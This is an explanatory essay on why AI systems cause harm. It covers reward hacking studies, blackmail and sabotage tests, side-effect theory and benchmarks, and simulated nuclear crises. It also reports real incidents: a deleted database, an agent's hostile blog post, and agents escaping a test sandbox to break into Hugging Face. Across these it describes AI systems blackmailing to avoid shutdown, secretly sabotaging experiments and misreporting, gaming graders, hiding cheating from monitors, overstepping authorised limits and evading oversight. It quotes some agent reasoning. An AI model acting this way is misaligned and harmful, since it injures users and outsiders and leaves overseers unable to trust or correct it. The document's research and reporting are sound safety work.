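Results differed greatly between tests, which the averages don't show. The worst model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts but gave hostile answers to questions like Betley's only 2.5% of the time. Two runs of the same model also differed greatly. Some of the misconduct may have had causes other than cheating, because a version of Olmo 7B that could not cheat also became slightly more misaligned.

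In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found little sign of malice in models that had learned to cheat. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on many kinds of programming task and let them discover on their own how to cheat. Both learned to cheat frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before starting, and it once replaced a basic part of the computer's software with a dummy that reported success whatever happened. But the models gave hostile answers only about 1% of the time, and they almost never behaved worse than before in tests of sabotage or cooperation with attackers.

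Wang and colleagues had found a similar split in 2025. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks, yet scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. That test counts malicious, illegal or unethical answers, but not a wish for power alone. On other tests, the same model more often gave confident answers it had no way of finding, and more often removed safety checks that slowed its work. A researcher who used only the main test would have concluded that learning to cheat had not made the model's other behavior worse.

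The documents about cheating may be one cause of the difference. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that these documents may teach a model to think of reward hacking as a single trait, which it associates with malicious characters. A model that finds its own way to cheat might regard cheating only as a useful skill. In Golechha's experiments, the documents alone made two of four models more misaligned, before any reinforcement learning. Hu, Wright and colleagues likewise found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing Claude's supposed tendency to cheat could make it cheat more or less, even though they contained no examples to copy. But the documents cannot be the whole explanation, because MacDiarmid's team also produced misalignment when they put the tricks in the prompt.

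The variety of tricks may also matter. A model that can always use the same few tricks might learn that it is the kind of character who cheats, while one that needs a different trick for each task might learn a collection of techniques instead. This would fit Yudelson and Ivanov's result, and perhaps the Hacker Opus result, which involved 80 environments. Yudelson and Ivanov admit that the explanation came after the fact and that their training may just have been too weak.

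Earlier safety training is another possible explanation. In reinforcement learning experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model without safety training became considerably more misaligned than one with it. A commenter proposed that developers' existing training had already separated cheating from evil in the two models tested in Yudelson and Ivanov's post. Both models still became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on bad examples, as Betley had done.

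The same commenter suggested that newer models have a better character to imitate, because the internet now contains many descriptions of coding agents that cheat on tests but are otherwise harmless. Suppose harmless cheats are ten times as common as villainous ones in the training text, and both would cheat equally often. By Bayes' rule, learning to cheat would make both characters more likely, but the harmless cheat would remain ten times as likely as the villain. Insecure code hidden from a trusting user has fewer innocent explanations, so it shifts the odds much further towards the villain.

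Astral Codex Ten similarly suggests that a model may regard cheating a grader as serving a good cause, since passing tests is its job. But if the act's moral meaning were decisive, telling the model that cheating is evil should have made it malicious. Yudelson and Ivanov tried this partway through training. The models cheated less for a while, then resumed cheating without becoming more hostile. In MacDiarmid's experiment, by contrast, a strict prohibition had made things worse.

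Astral Codex Ten also reports that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes from plans. A reflex, such as an irritating style of writing, carries over from training to ordinary use because the model does it without deliberating. A plan, such as breaking into a company to find the answers to a test, makes sense only where the test exists. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the type of grader matters more. A model can cheat an automatic checker outright but can only flatter a person, so it misbehaves more subtly with people. Both ideas explain Hacker Opus better than they explain the villain.

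No published comparison separates these causes. A clear test would train identical copies of one model on the same tasks and change only the documents, the variety of tricks or the earlier safety training. Published results may also overstate how easily learning to cheat makes a model malicious. Another commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post said that several private attempts to produce this effect had failed and gone unpublished.

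### Blackmail as a means to a goal

A model can also do deliberate harm without special training, if a situation tempts it enough. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test, a model working as an agent at a fictional company had access to an executive's emails and learned that the company planned to shut it down and that the executive was having an affair. Mentat's *Teaching the model why* reports that 16 models from five developers faced versions of the test, and Claude Opus 4 was among those that threatened to expose the affair.

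A model that hated people could have revealed the affair immediately, but that would have given up its only leverage over the executive. The blackmail was therefore instrumental harm and, at least as the model planned it, aimed at one person.

Anthropic's researchers deliberately gave the models no harmless way to reach their goals, as the programmer Simon Willison noted when he quoted the company's account. They found that the models "consistently chose harm over failure". When an ethical option existed, the models usually preferred it. This implies a negative w, since the models counted harm against an option, but not enough to accept failure. A vindictive agent would sometimes choose the harmful option even when a harmless one worked as well.

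Such a contrived scenario cannot show how often a model would blackmail someone in practice. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted in Willison (2026), said the exercise was meant to produce something visceral enough to make the risk real to policymakers. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate of up to 96% was measured in a situation built to make blackmail attractive, and the model may have been continuing a familiar story.

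Kutasov and colleagues blame the blackmail largely on safety training that covered little besides chats. When they added tools to that training, the model's misconduct fell substantially in the blackmail test and similar ones, even though the tools were no use for the training requests. The model had apparently learned to associate restraint with chats. Other models' behavior also depended on the setting. MacDiarmid's model behaved well in chats but not when programming, and Hacker Opus behaved well when there was no grader.

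*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures, some of which fit neither malice nor the pursuit of a score. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a research project that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini objected that the model would then be unable to say that it withdrew its consent. When the project leader overruled it, Gemini secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so that the procedure would change nothing, and reported that it had succeeded. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions.

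Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed an unauthorised change once in 20 runs. The ten other models never did so in 200 runs, though many of them interfered openly. Gemini seems to have acted to protect another model, which is closer to Amodei's worry about moral ideas taken too far than to hatred or a desire for reward.

Motives can also seem to change between runs of the same scenario. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a fictional company hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors, but later refused to invent the board's approval for it. In another, it recognised the fraud and warned the investors despite the founder's orders. The model seems indifferent to the victims in the first run but seems to care about them in the second. The hot mess theory predicts this kind of variation, although small differences between the runs may have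 changed what the model knew.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by such results. They developed the Gemini scenario by testing it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might fail in versions that nobody tried. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It concealed its sabotage in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to tell whether the suspicion affected what it did.

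### Whether written reasoning reveals motives

Much of the evidence about motive comes from what models write before they act. Hacker Opus wrote about satisfying the grader, and Gemini wrote that it should "intervene subtly". These statements are useful because they often match what the model does next, but training can make them misleading.

In some runs, Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 32B with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which lowers a model's reward as its behaviour moves further from where it started. The model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the cheating. The version trained without the penalty wrote openly about cheating and showed more misalignment on other tests. The researchers suspect that the penalised model had memorised the trick and no longer needed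 to reason about it.

A model can also write a villain's reasons because they suit the story, as the Assistant did when it completed a thought about its secret goal by naming paperclips. Qi and colleagues avoided relying on the model's own account by comparing the same model's behaviour with and without a grader. This method still depends on the model believing that no grader is there, and a capable model may come to assume that someone is always watching.

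## Whether greater skill makes harm more precise

We can know what an AI wants without knowing how much else it will damage in getting it. Suppose a demolition crew has to bring down one building. Greater skill helps it do that. Skill also helps it leave the houses next door standing, if it has some reason to spare them, such as fear of a lawsuit. But total harm also depends on how many buildings the crew brings down and whether anyone is inside them. A crew that works faster and charges less may get far more work, so total harm can rise even if each job does less damage to the neighbours' houses than the last.

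### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Stuart Russell has argued that a system that optimises a few variables will often push the others to extreme values, because it will give up any amount of a variable it ignores for a tiny gain in one it optimises. If people care about one of the ignored variables, the result can be terrible for them.

Suppose a factory and a river share ten units of water. The factory uses y units and the river keeps r, so y + r = 10. People want both factory output and a clean river, and the true value of any division is y × r. At the start each has 5 units, and the value is 25. An agent that cares only about output then begins to divert water to the factory. A weak agent may reach 7 units for the factory and 3 for the river, which lowers the value to 21. A strong agent takes all ten units for the factory, and the value falls to 0.

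The strong agent wastes nothing, because every unit the river loses goes into output. It therefore has no reason to stop on the grounds that needless harm wastes resources.

Now suppose the agent has some use for the river and maximises y + k√r, where k sets how much the river matters to it. Leaving slightly more water in the river lowers y by 1 and raises k√r by k/(2√r) per unit of water. The agent stops diverting water when these two effects are equal, at r = k²/4.

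| Agent | Output y | River r | True value y × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting point) | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Weak, cares only about output | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Strong, cares only about output | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong, k = 1 | 9.75 | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| Strong, k = 4 | 6 | 4 | 24 |

A strong agent with a little concern for the river does much more damage than a weak agent with none, while a strong agent with a lot of concern does less damage than either. A skilled agent spares only what it values or needs. It protects the river equally whether k comes from affection or from a need for cooling water, but the need ends once the agent finds another coolant. The form of the concern also matters. If the agent valued each unit of river at a constant half unit of output, it would keep none of the river.

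Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, people care about a set of features of the world, but the machine's objective counts only some of them. People always prefer more of each feature, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. Each feature has a minimum level. If the machine settles into a final state, every feature missing from its objective will be at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could trade some of that feature for more of one that counts.

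That need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. A further theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. Name any level of wellbeing, however low. A machine that fully optimises a fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push people below that level, whichever features the objective includes, if two conditions hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level must be compact, which here means closed and bounded.
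- At least one feature missing from the objective has a low enough floor.

Changing the river example shows what each condition does. If people valued the sum y + r instead of the product, every division of the water would be worth 10, however lopsided, and the strong agent would do no harm. If people still valued the product but the shape of the riverbed kept four units out of the agent's reach, the agent would have to stop at a division of 6 and 4, which is worth 24.

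The theorem concerns where optimisation ends up, and people may benefit for a while before it gets there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website's recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 on each. If the system counts only revenue and engagement, and no score can fall below zero, it will end with about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on the others, a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the total rises at first, levels off, and then falls quickly.

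The same can happen to the river. If the factory starts with 2 units and the river with 8, the value is 16. An agent that moves three units from the river to the factory raises the value to 25, and one that moves all eight lowers it to 0. A company that tested only the weaker agent would conclude that it had chosen a good objective.

There is also experimental evidence for this. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes a finding by Alexander Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often achieved "higher proxy reward and lower true reward than less capable agents". The proxy reward is the score the agent receives, and the true reward is what its designers wanted.

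Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) goes further and argues that an obedient AI may be more dangerous than a rebellious one, citing YouTube's promotion of controversy to hold viewers' attention. But the danger in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model comes from leaving things out of a fixed objective, and a language model trained on human writing probably leaves out much less than a system that counts clicks. How much weight a language model gives something may matter more than whether the model represents it at all.

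### Building restraint in

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if a machine can leave every feature missing from its objective exactly as it was, because any gain it makes is then a real gain. With two spare units of water, an agent that had to leave the river at 5 could raise output to 7, for a value of 35. With no spare water, it could not raise output at all. The harder problem is that nobody can list everything a machine should leave alone.

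Researchers have therefore looked for penalties that need no list. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposed one that Alexander Turner developed in his thesis. The agent has its main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with that task. It loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the formula:

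R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is how much the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i after that action. The baseline action, a₀, is usually doing nothing. Scale(s) can be the total the agent could achieve on all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. λ sets how cautious the agent is.

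Suppose a robot earns 5 points for carrying a box by a direct route, which smashes a greenhouse, and 4 for going round. If it did nothing, it could score 10 on each of three auxiliary goals, for a total of 30. Smashing the greenhouse cuts one of these scores to 4, so the penalty is the 6 points lost divided by 30, or 0.2. This penalty is multiplied by λ and subtracted from the robot's reward. If λ is 10, the direct route is worth 3, so the robot goes round. If λ is 1, the direct route is worth 4.8, so the robot smashes the greenhouse.

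The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that seized a warehouse full of computers would become able to achieve much more, so the method would penalize it. The method therefore discourages both breaking things and the pursuit of resources that Omohundro predicted. In Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents in simple test environments did their tasks and avoided side effects although nobody had specified what counted as a side effect, even when the auxiliary goals were random.

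The method has weaknesses outside such environments. The penalty measures changes in what the agent can do, which is only a proxy for harm to others. The agent incurs no penalty for poisoning a river that none of its auxiliary goals depends on. It might also avoid most of the penalty by building a second machine to gather resources, since its own abilities would stay much the same.

Choosing λ is also difficult. If it is too high, the agent does nothing useful, and if it is too low, the penalty has no effect. The penalty for destruction also doesn't grow with the scale of the agent's plans. If the auxiliary scores cannot fall below zero, losing all of them makes the ratio 1, so the penalty for wrecking everything is at most λ. An agent that could gain more reward than that by wrecking everything would do so. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes adjusting λ as the agent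 works, with a statistical method that limits the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This is useful for mistakes that people can survive and count, but a low rate offers little protection if one bad outcome is irreversible.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline, because a car on a bend will leave the road if nobody steers it. Other penalties compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted, which creates a different problem. If a robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, it can collect the reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, since the vase would have broken without the robot.

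A cruder approach is to limit how hard a machine optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among the works that discuss this approach. In the river example, it means using the weak agent and giving up whatever good the strong one could have done.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for people to keep changing the objective. If the factory has 2 units and the river 8, the overseer tells the agent to raise output, then tells it to stop when each has 5. This fails if the agent destroys things for almost no gain, because the overseer can then prevent a loss only by switching the agent off at once. So they assume an efficient agent, which never uses up a feature without gaining something in return. Then people can choose objectives that guarantee small improvements.

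Efficiency therefore helps, as people who expect capable AI to avoid waste believe. But the guarantee also requires the machine to change the world slowly enough for people to react, and not to interfere when they try to correct it. A stronger agent could move all eight units before the overseer looked again.

### Tests of side effects in working agents

In 2026, several teams gave language model agents harmless requests, with no attacker trying to mislead them, and checked what the agents did beyond the request. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared these with the changes the agent made. An agent might cancel a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel one, or reply to a customer and also comment on an internal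 ticket nobody had mentioned.

Eleven models from several companies made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and 8.4% on the other tasks. In an ambiguous request, for instance, two emails might match the user's description, and the agent would pick one instead of asking. Rates differed greatly among models that completed similar shares of the tasks, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected someone outside the organisation. The researchers did not measure how much harm the changes would do, and some, such as an extra comment on a ticket, may harm nobody.

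*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines more destructive behaviour by programming agents. In one task, the user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and numbers the lines. The script must not add the same lines again if the user runs it more than once. An agent can meet this requirement by emptying the first file, which completes the task but removes the contents of a file the user never asked it to touch.

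To find such cases, Chen and colleagues had one model repeatedly make small changes to ordinary programming tasks until another model completed the task but also did damage. They kept the 150 best examples and gave them to four stronger models that had taken no part in the search. On average, these models completed 95% of the tasks, and in 58% of all cases they both completed the task and did the damage. Stronger models therefore still make many of these mistakes, but the 58% figure does not measure how often agents do damage in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks on which weaker models had already done harm. Human reviewers checked a sample of 25 tasks and judged 84% of them to be fair tests.

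OpenAI built a test based on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it is allowed to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, while its successor GPT-6 Astra never did.

The three tests allow six comparisons between related models. Rates from different tests are not comparable, because the tasks differ so much.

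| What the test counts | Older or smaller model | Newer or larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised changes (*Task Success Is Not Enough*) | GPT-5.4-mini: 17.4% | GPT-5.4: 7.5% |
| Same | Gemini 3 Flash: 12.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 5.5% |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 12.4% | Claude Opus 4.6: 13.4% |
| Task completed with damage (Chen and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8: 72.0% | Claude Opus 5: 56.2% |
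| Same | GPT-5.5-Pro: 53.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 50.7% |
| Going beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The newer or larger model did better in five of the six pairs. Two of the differences, between the Claude 4.6 models and between GPT-5.5-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, are small enough to be chance. Some of the improvement may also come from doing less. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes of the eleven models, but its task completion rate was about ten percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Flash's. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, telling three models to confirm their actions first cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% and task completion by 13–17 percentage points.

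Even so, these results suggest that newer agents do less collateral damage per task. They do not show that skill is the cause, because developers also train newer models to behave better. Total damage could still grow if people give agents more tasks. Despite the large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, Opus 5 would do damage as many times in total as Opus 4.8 if people gave it about 28% more tasks of this kind.

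The software around a model can matter more than the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 500 scenarios in four products that let a language model write code and operate a computer. In one scenario, a user asks the model to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a company's database password. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took actions outside its authority in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. The products completed similar shares of the tasks, so OpenHands's low rate was not the result of leaving more tasks unfinished.

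Rates this low depend on someone being available to answer. The models' ranking also varied by product, with Sonnet 4.6 doing worse than two Chinese models in Claude Code but better than both in Codex CLI. Human reviewers disagreed with about a quarter of the automatic checker's reported violations in a sample, though all the disputed cases came from one type of scenario.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether agents overstep because they do not know where the limits are. They prepared two versions of 76 scenarios, which differed only in whether they told the agent what it was authorised to do. In Claude Code, removing this text raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of violations from 3.9% to 15.8%, and the other two models' rates rose by about 17 percentage points. The effect was much smaller in a more varied set of scenarios. The agents usually respected stated limits, so much of this damage is closer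 to carelessness than to indifference.

Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity concluded that it is aware at the time that these actions cross a line. Better understanding would not prevent this kind of harm, contrary to what Pinker's argument would suggest. Anthropic also rated Mythos 5 slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview on alignment, so alignment does not improve steadily from one generation to the next.

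OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. Astra was also significantly less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls in simulated workplaces.

But Astra is good at recognising tests, and Transformer reports concerns that it may be behaving well to pass them. OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, objects to any general claim about alignment that rests on tests of everyday tasks. The objection is right about alignment in general, but today's agents would do most of their collateral damage in everyday tasks, so a halving of serious flags is meaningful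 evidence on that narrower question.

### Limited nuclear strikes in simulated crises

None of these office and programming tasks involves an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. The options ranged from surrender through conventional war to all-out nuclear attack. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident or a failure of command, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

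At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy the other country, but actual strategic war was rare.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
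| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages for all-out war represent three cases. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation's accident rule made its choice more violent.

In one of those accidents, a precise plan had an imprecise result. GPT-5.2 was about to lose a game with a deadline when it ordered several low-yield strikes on enemy troops, supplies and artillery, "explicitly avoiding population centers". The accident rule turned the order into full strategic war, which in reality would have killed enormous numbers of the civilians GPT-5.2 had tried to spare. Gemini, by contrast, threatened in another game to attack the enemy's population centres unless the enemy stopped fighting.

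Opponents can also widen a limited attack. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time after a tactical nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. A leader who orders a small strike controls what it hits, but the total harm depends on how the enemy responds.

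The models' restraint depended heavily on the situation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in open-ended games and in all of its appearances in games with a deadline. Claude, which won the most games, used tactical nuclear weapons most readily but was the only model that never reached all-out war. This fits the idea that a skilled player uses only as much force as it needs, but three models are far too few to establish a link between skill and restraint.

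The simulation is a weak guide to what these models would do with real weapons. They played fictional leaders in a game that rewarded victory, and the instructions described one of those leaders as tolerant of risk. Payne suggests that the models may have learned from Cold War writing on strategy to treat battlefield nuclear weapons as usable. The options also measured how far each side escalated, not how many people would die, so a "limited" strike in one game could have been deadlier than a similar one in another.

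## What AI agents did when they damaged real systems

Since 2025, AI agents have damaged real systems, whereas the wars in Payne's work were simulated and most of the experiments on motive were set in fictional companies. In each real case, we can ask what the agent was trying to do, what it knew about the harm, and whom it hurt besides its target.

### A deleted database and a hostile blog post

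In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he could not recover the data, but he did.

The agent seems to have been trying to fix a fault that did not exist. When Lemkin asked what had happened, it wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty results. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model asked to explain a mistake may write what a person would write. But nothing suggests that destroying the data was its goal. It ignored a clear instruction and mainly harmed the man it was working for. Replit then began separating test databases from live ones so that a similar mistake would do less damage.

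The second case looks more like spite. In February 2026 an AI agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a free and widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, turned it down because the project reserved such simple tasks for human newcomers. The agent looked into his background and published a blog post that named him, accused him of prejudice against AI, and speculated that he felt threatened. Its anonymous operator later shared the instructions that set its character, which included holding strong opinions and not backing down.

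The agent deliberately attacked one man, but its motive is less clear. The post could have been revenge, or an attempt to pressure the project into accepting the code, which would make it instrumental harm. The agent apologised soon afterwards, so it doesn't seem to have held a lasting grudge. Angry posts by programmers whose work was rejected are common on the internet, and an agent instructed never to back down already resembles the people who write them. The case is therefore closer to Amodei's worry about motives that models learn from human writing than to indifference.

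### How a test led to an attack on Hugging Face

The incident of July 2026 was far larger. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but many found a way to communicate, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

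OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. A second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day. It describes what two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, learned from the agents' messages and written reasoning.

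The incident began with tasks that had no proper solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before then, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. On 8 July a stuck agent left a request for help in an internal service the agents shared. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

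Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they concluded from it that a grader would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They broke into another company to get past the grader they expected. As Wijk and colleagues explain, OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

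Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and most gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or computers that the group could use | 66 |
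| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators classified about 60% of the agents as taking part in the attack mainly to learn about the grader. They did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but the rest of the evidence is consistent with them. One of the main organisers hoped that Hugging Face's computers might run the programs in its own test, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack when other agents found no sign of this. An agent that wanted to hurt Hugging Face would have had no reason to lose interest at that point.

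The way the agents treated one another is harder to explain as score-seeking. Some ran risky experiments that could ruin their own attempt at the task to learn something useful to the others. Organisers recruited agents that had little working time left or believed they had already spoiled their chances, and pressed the reluctant ones. One agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining time, then went ahead because the information would be valuable to many others. Some of these agents had little to lose, but others shared discoveries they could not benefit from themselves. Anthropic's reward-seeking model, by contrast, showed no sign of seeking rewards beyond its current task.

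OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating spread from training in which it had taught models to work in teams. If so, the agents were loyal to a team that nobody had assigned them to. This loyalty made the attack possible, because together they did things that none of them could have done alone. It also weakens the idea that AI failures will come from agents with no consistent aim. Hundreds of agents kept to one project for days, although the group was disorganised in places and agents sometimes wrecked one another's work.

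### What the agents knew, and which ones refused

Many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and none concluded that it was allowed. One acknowledged that attacking an outside company was out of bounds, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it.

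A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and would not join, and another that recognised an attack on infrastructure and decided against it. Some agents took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. Others kept taking part but set limits. One had the power to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials. Another suggested to the group that they send the owner of a private dataset a polite email asking for access. An agent, apparently the one that had found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, vetoed the idea as manipulative.

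In the formula G + wH, these limits suggest that w was slightly negative for some agents. They gave up small advantages to avoid certain harms, but rarely gave up the attack. They also dropped their scruples easily when other agents pressed them. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and carried on.

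Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did, because they thought it was not their task or saw no easy way to do it. The agents put far more effort into deceiving the grader. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked part of the record of its own actions, though only in small trials. Agents rarely tried to hide from people, and when they did, they mostly gave harmful uploads dull, innocent labels.

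### What they damaged

In its technical report, OpenAI states that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They gained the equivalent of administrator control over one group of machines. Before that, they had taken over an application run by a customer of another company, Modal, and used it as a base. They also used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset.

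OpenAI's own systems were also affected. A few days before the attack, heavy activity by earlier agents had knocked out the shared internal service, and on 19 July agents gained administrator control of a group of its research computers. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

The failure of the internal service was collateral harm, because the agents gained nothing from it. The break-in at Hugging Face was instrumental harm to an outsider. Hugging Face had no part in the agents' assigned task, but they targeted it because they thought breaking in would help them.

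The evidence about motives has serious gaps. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the attackers look better than they were. They could not rule out that Sol had misled them deliberately. They also could not question the research model that did most of the damage.

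OpenAI could remove confidential details, though the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also admit that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their findings. Their investigation stopped at 13 July, so it does not cover why agents went on to attack OpenAI's own network. It also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

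### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. It found three among 141,006 test runs and later a fourth, which a search of about 481 million transcripts confirmed. In all four, a Claude model was trying to retrieve a flag in a hacking exercise built by the same outside company. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access. The instructions also set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

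| Model | What it did | What it made of the target | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information | Treated it as part of the exercise | The model used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs against one company) | Copied user records and deleted an account | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
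| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside machines, then entered a security company's database | Kept deciding that the internet was simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's system | Thought it was simulated, then recognised a real company | The model stopped |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had false information about their situation, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi adds that the company made a similar argument in a letter to Congress and later retreated from it.

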